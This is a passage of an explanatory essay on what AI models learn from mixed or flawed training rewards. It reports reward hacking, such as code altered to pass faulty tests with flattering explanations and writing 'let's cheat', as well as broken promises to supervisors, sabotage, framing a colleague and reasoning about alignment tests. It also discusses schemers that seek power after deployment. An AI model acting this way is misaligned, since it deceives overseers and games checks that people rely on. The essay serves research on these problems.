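| Altered to pass the faulty test, with a flattering explanation | 10 | 8 | 18 |

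The developers want the first program. A model motivated to give them what they want earns 15, so training favours any motive that leads to the third program instead. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of such motives.

Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at a close cause of that, such as reward. Schemers aim at something that being selected makes possible. For example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run might seek high reward now to gain influence once the company deploys it. The third family, which the essay calls optimal kludges, combines narrower motives that together earn the maximum reward. Here, one motive to pass every test and another to please the reader would be enough.

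All three choose the third program in training, but they could behave very differently afterwards. A reward-seeker may act as though it were still in training. A schemer will probably seek power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. A kludge may behave much as it did in training, or it may not pursue any goal consistently.

Fitness-seekers also differ in what they want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes a model that wants reward for the whole episode from one that wants the return on its current action, which is only the reward still to come. If all 18 points arrive at the end, and later rewards count in full, every action has a return of 18 and the two models behave identically. If the 10 points for tests arrive before the model writes its explanation, the return on writing it is only 8. A model that cares only about its current action then has no further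 interest in the tests. A third type wants to be deployed and would give up reward to achieve that. According to the essay, real motives probably won't fit neatly into these categories.

Mallen and Shlegeris note in a footnote to their essay that training might also leave a model wanting to serve its developers, as intended, but mistakenly believing that they want the faulty test passed. Its behaviour in training would again be the same. The difference would appear if the developers corrected that belief, because this model would then stop trying to pass the faulty test.

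### How a kludge differs from a weighted sum

A kludge comes closest of the three to wanting the mixture. If its motives to pass tests and to please the reward model have equal weight, it values exactly what the training reward measures. But training doesn't fix those weights exactly. In the earlier choice between A, B and C, C was best at any λ between 0.3 and 0.7, so a model trained on that choice at λ = 0.5 could end up with a weight of 0.4 on V and still choose C every time.

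Now suppose the model has to choose between two new options, F with V = 10 and P = 2, and G with V = 3 and P = 8. The training mixture scores F at 6 and G at 5.5, so it favours F. With a weight of 0.4 on V, F scores 5.2 and G scores 6, so the model picks G and V is 3 instead of 10. Training on more varied choices would narrow the range of weights that fit them.

A kludge may also have no set rate for trading V against P. If an answer key scores maths problems and a reward model scores poems, a model with a separate motive for each kind of task earns full reward without ever having to compare the two. If it were asked for a proof in verse, it would have to trade correctness against style, and its training would not have determined how. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that Anthropic researchers found a model that cared about reward hacking when writing code but behaved well in conversation.

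Some motives in a kludge matter only occasionally. For example, a motive to pass faulty tests has no effect when none of the tests are faulty. Others may be fixed rules about the action itself rather than its results, such as closing every bracket.

A reward-seeker doesn't want the mixture either. If developers raised λ from 0.5 to 0.9 and told the model, a competent reward-seeker would change its behaviour at once, but a model that had come to value V and P equally would keep weighting them equally until further training changed its values.

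### Which motive wins?

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference. Reward is like the evidence, and everything else that makes a motive likely is like the prior. The prior matters because today's training is far from exhaustive. Many models probably never learn some hacks that would have earned reward, because they never try them, and so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from human text. Developers also test models and retrain the ones they dislike, so reward is not the only thing that determines which motives are selected.

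A single general goal might need fewer parameters than a long list of habits, which favours fitness-seeking and scheming. Training is also more likely to find a schemer because very many long-term goals would lead to scheming. But a schemer has to work out that reward serves its goal, while a reward-seeker can skip that step, and specialised habits are faster still. If a schemer only pursues reward in training, its long-term goal may also fade, leaving a reward-seeker.

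Variety in training may favour general motives. With a hundred kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one is reinforced in about 1% of episodes, while a motive that helps with all of them can be reinforced in every episode. *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 essay, presents a toy model of this in which reward-seeking starts out rare. With enough variety, reward-seeking won however rare it was at the start, and the boundary between winning and losing was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. A commenter credited the essay with the further idea that a motive may also win by improving faster, since thinking about reward could help a model find better strategies.

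Variety in training can therefore help or hurt. In CoinRun, it separated the coin from the right-hand end of the level, so the model learned a better goal. But variety can't separate the intended goal from reward itself if reward always follows that goal, and it gives training more chances to strengthen a general motive to seek reward.

The solution a model learns may also depend on which strategies it happens to explore first. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how this can happen. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that gets caught trying a hack early and never tries a subtler version that would have been rewarded. They concede that their own model of training will predict little if such accidents dominate.

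### Values as influences on decisions

The alignment researcher Alex Turner doubts that a trained agent has to be maximising anything. In Turner's view, reward builds decision-making habits into a model, and the model's values are those habits, each active only in some situations. For example, people who value sweets might take one when they see it, or plan a trip to the shop when they are hungry. They would still value sweets if they lost one of these habits, and they are not trying to maximise an internal sweetness score. A question about what happens when someone "maximises" this value may therefore not apply to any real person.

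Turner uses two children to illustrate what this means for Goodhart's law. One cares about whether a parent thinks they work hard, and the other cares about working hard. Both may study, but only the first has a reason to look for ways to seem hard-working without working hard. Likewise, an AI that wanted to make diamonds and could predict its own thinking would avoid plans that merely tricked it into expecting diamonds, because those plans produce fewer diamonds.

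The argument is persuasive about an agent that already has the right value, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. The CoinRun agents ran to the right because they had learned to, not because they had fooled themselves about coins. A habit of pursuing P can lower V even if the agent never searches for errors in P.

Critics replied to Turner that training favours compact solutions, so a model that must solve many kinds of problem would rely on a general problem-solving routine with a few simple goals rather than many separate habits. Turner answered that people solve all kinds of problems without constantly searching for the best way to serve one fixed objective. The dispute is over which outcome is more likely, and Mallen and Shlegeris's model can describe either, since it counts even "close the bracket" as a motive.

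Reflection could change the answer. The editor who featured Mallen and Shlegeris's essay on its forum objected that it omits reflection, which the editor expects to be among the main influences on powerful AIs' motives. In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that reflection might even be the dominant influence. Mallen also acknowledged that the essay's model omits many of the concrete ways motives form. Mallen expects something like cultural evolution once AIs have lasting memories and communicate with each other, so motives could keep changing after training ends.

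The earlier options show how reflection might make a model's motives more coherent. If its two motives take turns deciding, the model averages 5 on both V and P, the same as the coin toss. If it compared its decisions across occasions, it would notice that always choosing C gives 7 on both. That policy would satisfy both motives better, and the model would then act as though it were maximising a weighted sum. But the weights would come from a compromise between its motives and need not match the λ in its training reward.

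### When learned hacking spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack coding tasks also showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated evaluations. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Anthropic told a pretrained model about possible hacks, through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it on coding tasks that allowed them. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists sabotage and cooperation with malicious users among the results. Since the reward concerned only the coding tasks, the models seem to have learned something broader than a way to pass tests.

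Three remedies worked: preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training, and changing how the training prompt framed hacking. The third, inoculation prompting, makes the instructions match what the reward encourages, for instance by permitting the hacks. It is the most informative about motives because the model can earn the same reward for the same hack with or without permission. With permission, though, the model is no longer practising disobedience when it hacks. If models trained with and without permission generalise differently, the reward alone didn't determine what they learned.

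Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the spread with four open models. Their reward was a mixture, with a weight of 4 on passing the tests and 1 on using the required format. The models learned to hack fairly consistently, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one evaluation, but its rates of misaligned behaviour on three others were between 2.5% and 5.5%. Hacking also can't explain all of the misalignment, because two of the four models had become more misaligned after training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning.

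Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and trained two models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wide range of hackable coding tasks. Both learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But misalignment stayed at about zero on the six evaluations from Anthropic's study, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

They also tested the reverse framing by telling the model, from partway through training, that hacking was evil and absolutely forbidden. The reward dipped briefly, then recovered as the model went back to hacking, and its scores for broader misalignment hardly changed. In the transcripts they read, the model never mentioned the warning. So framing doesn't always shape what a model learns, perhaps because a model can learn to ignore it.

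Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models acquired a set of hacks and a mild inclination to use them. The models exploited tasks that resembled their training, but on other tasks they often gave up after one attempt. A general drive for reward should have raised hacking fairly evenly wherever there was reward to gain. The researchers acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a stronger drive. Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they do after supervised training on bad examples.

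### Rewarding a rule and its violation

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, came closer to testing a mixture of opposed rewards. They first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, which included rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. Then they rewarded it for breaking one of the rules.

In one experiment, the new reward favoured answering harmful requests that came in a particular form. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models trained on the constitution had reached only 60% by then but had roughly caught up after 120 steps. When training also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate at 120 steps was 65%. In a second experiment on hackable coding tasks, adding the constitution reward didn't reduce hacking.

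This mixture alternated between scorers, and a model could tell from the form of the request which one applied. It could therefore satisfy each scorer in its own setting, as a kludge would. The constitution's effects also depended on the setting. After learning to hack code, the constitution-trained models still cheated less than the original model on single-turn writing tasks.

The models' written reasons are harder to interpret. The constitution-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. These arguments may be a habit left over from the constitution training, which used examples in which the model considered its rules before answering, and they may have little influence on the decision. Two results weaken the case that the models still held a value against harm and had to argue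 it away. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted the new reward for about as long, and reminding the models of their constitution didn't restore their refusals.

### Does the model follow its grader?

Models sometimes reason explicitly about how a task is scored. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's alignment blog that such reasoning became more common during part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, the model noted a possible alignment test in 20.6% of responses, up from 2%, although it hadn't trained on such tasks. Longer reasoning alone didn't explain the increase.

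Reasoning about reward is different from being motivated by it. In one scenario, the model considered more and more possibilities for what the grader might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. In another, later training cut reasoning about graders and oversight from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. That training may have improved the model's motives or only stopped it from writing the old ones down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which had happened.

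In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They test for it by changing those beliefs rather than relying on what the model writes. They train one copy of a model on synthetic documents which state that the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code while the developers prefer single ones. They train a second copy on documents that state the reverse. If each copy adopts the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader.

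The test has to set the two preferences against each other, because a model that learned only that the grader liked double quotation marks might use them after inferring that users liked them too. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

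They then applied the test to four stages of o3's training, again without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew, while its preferences between other parties changed little. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. In a further test, of honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

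| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to score well. This is stronger evidence about motives than a high rate of broken promises would be, because the task was the same and only the model's beliefs differed. It still doesn't show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or for some further purpose. The evidence also covers only these tasks, and it isn't direct evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training.

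Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable tasks differently, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. That representation therefore influenced the model's decisions, whether or not the model mentioned graders.

Højmark and colleagues used the same method to test two models that others had trained to hack, built on GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. List style has nothing to do with cheating, so the GPT-OSS model, at least, had learned more than a toolkit of hacks. But these were coding tasks, so the results can't distinguish a motive tied to coding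 from a general one.

A similar test could show what a model trained on a mixed reward comes to want. Developers could train a model on λV + (1 − λ)P, then lead one copy to believe that the grader now counts only V and another to believe that it counts only P. If the model were a reward-seeker, the two copies would behave very differently. If it had come to value V and P themselves, both copies would keep trading one for the other at the old rate, and developers could measure that rate by offering a range of new choices like F and G. The same approach could help with the earlier dispute over whether an AI might care slightly about people, by checking whether its concern persists when it believes that nobody rewards it.
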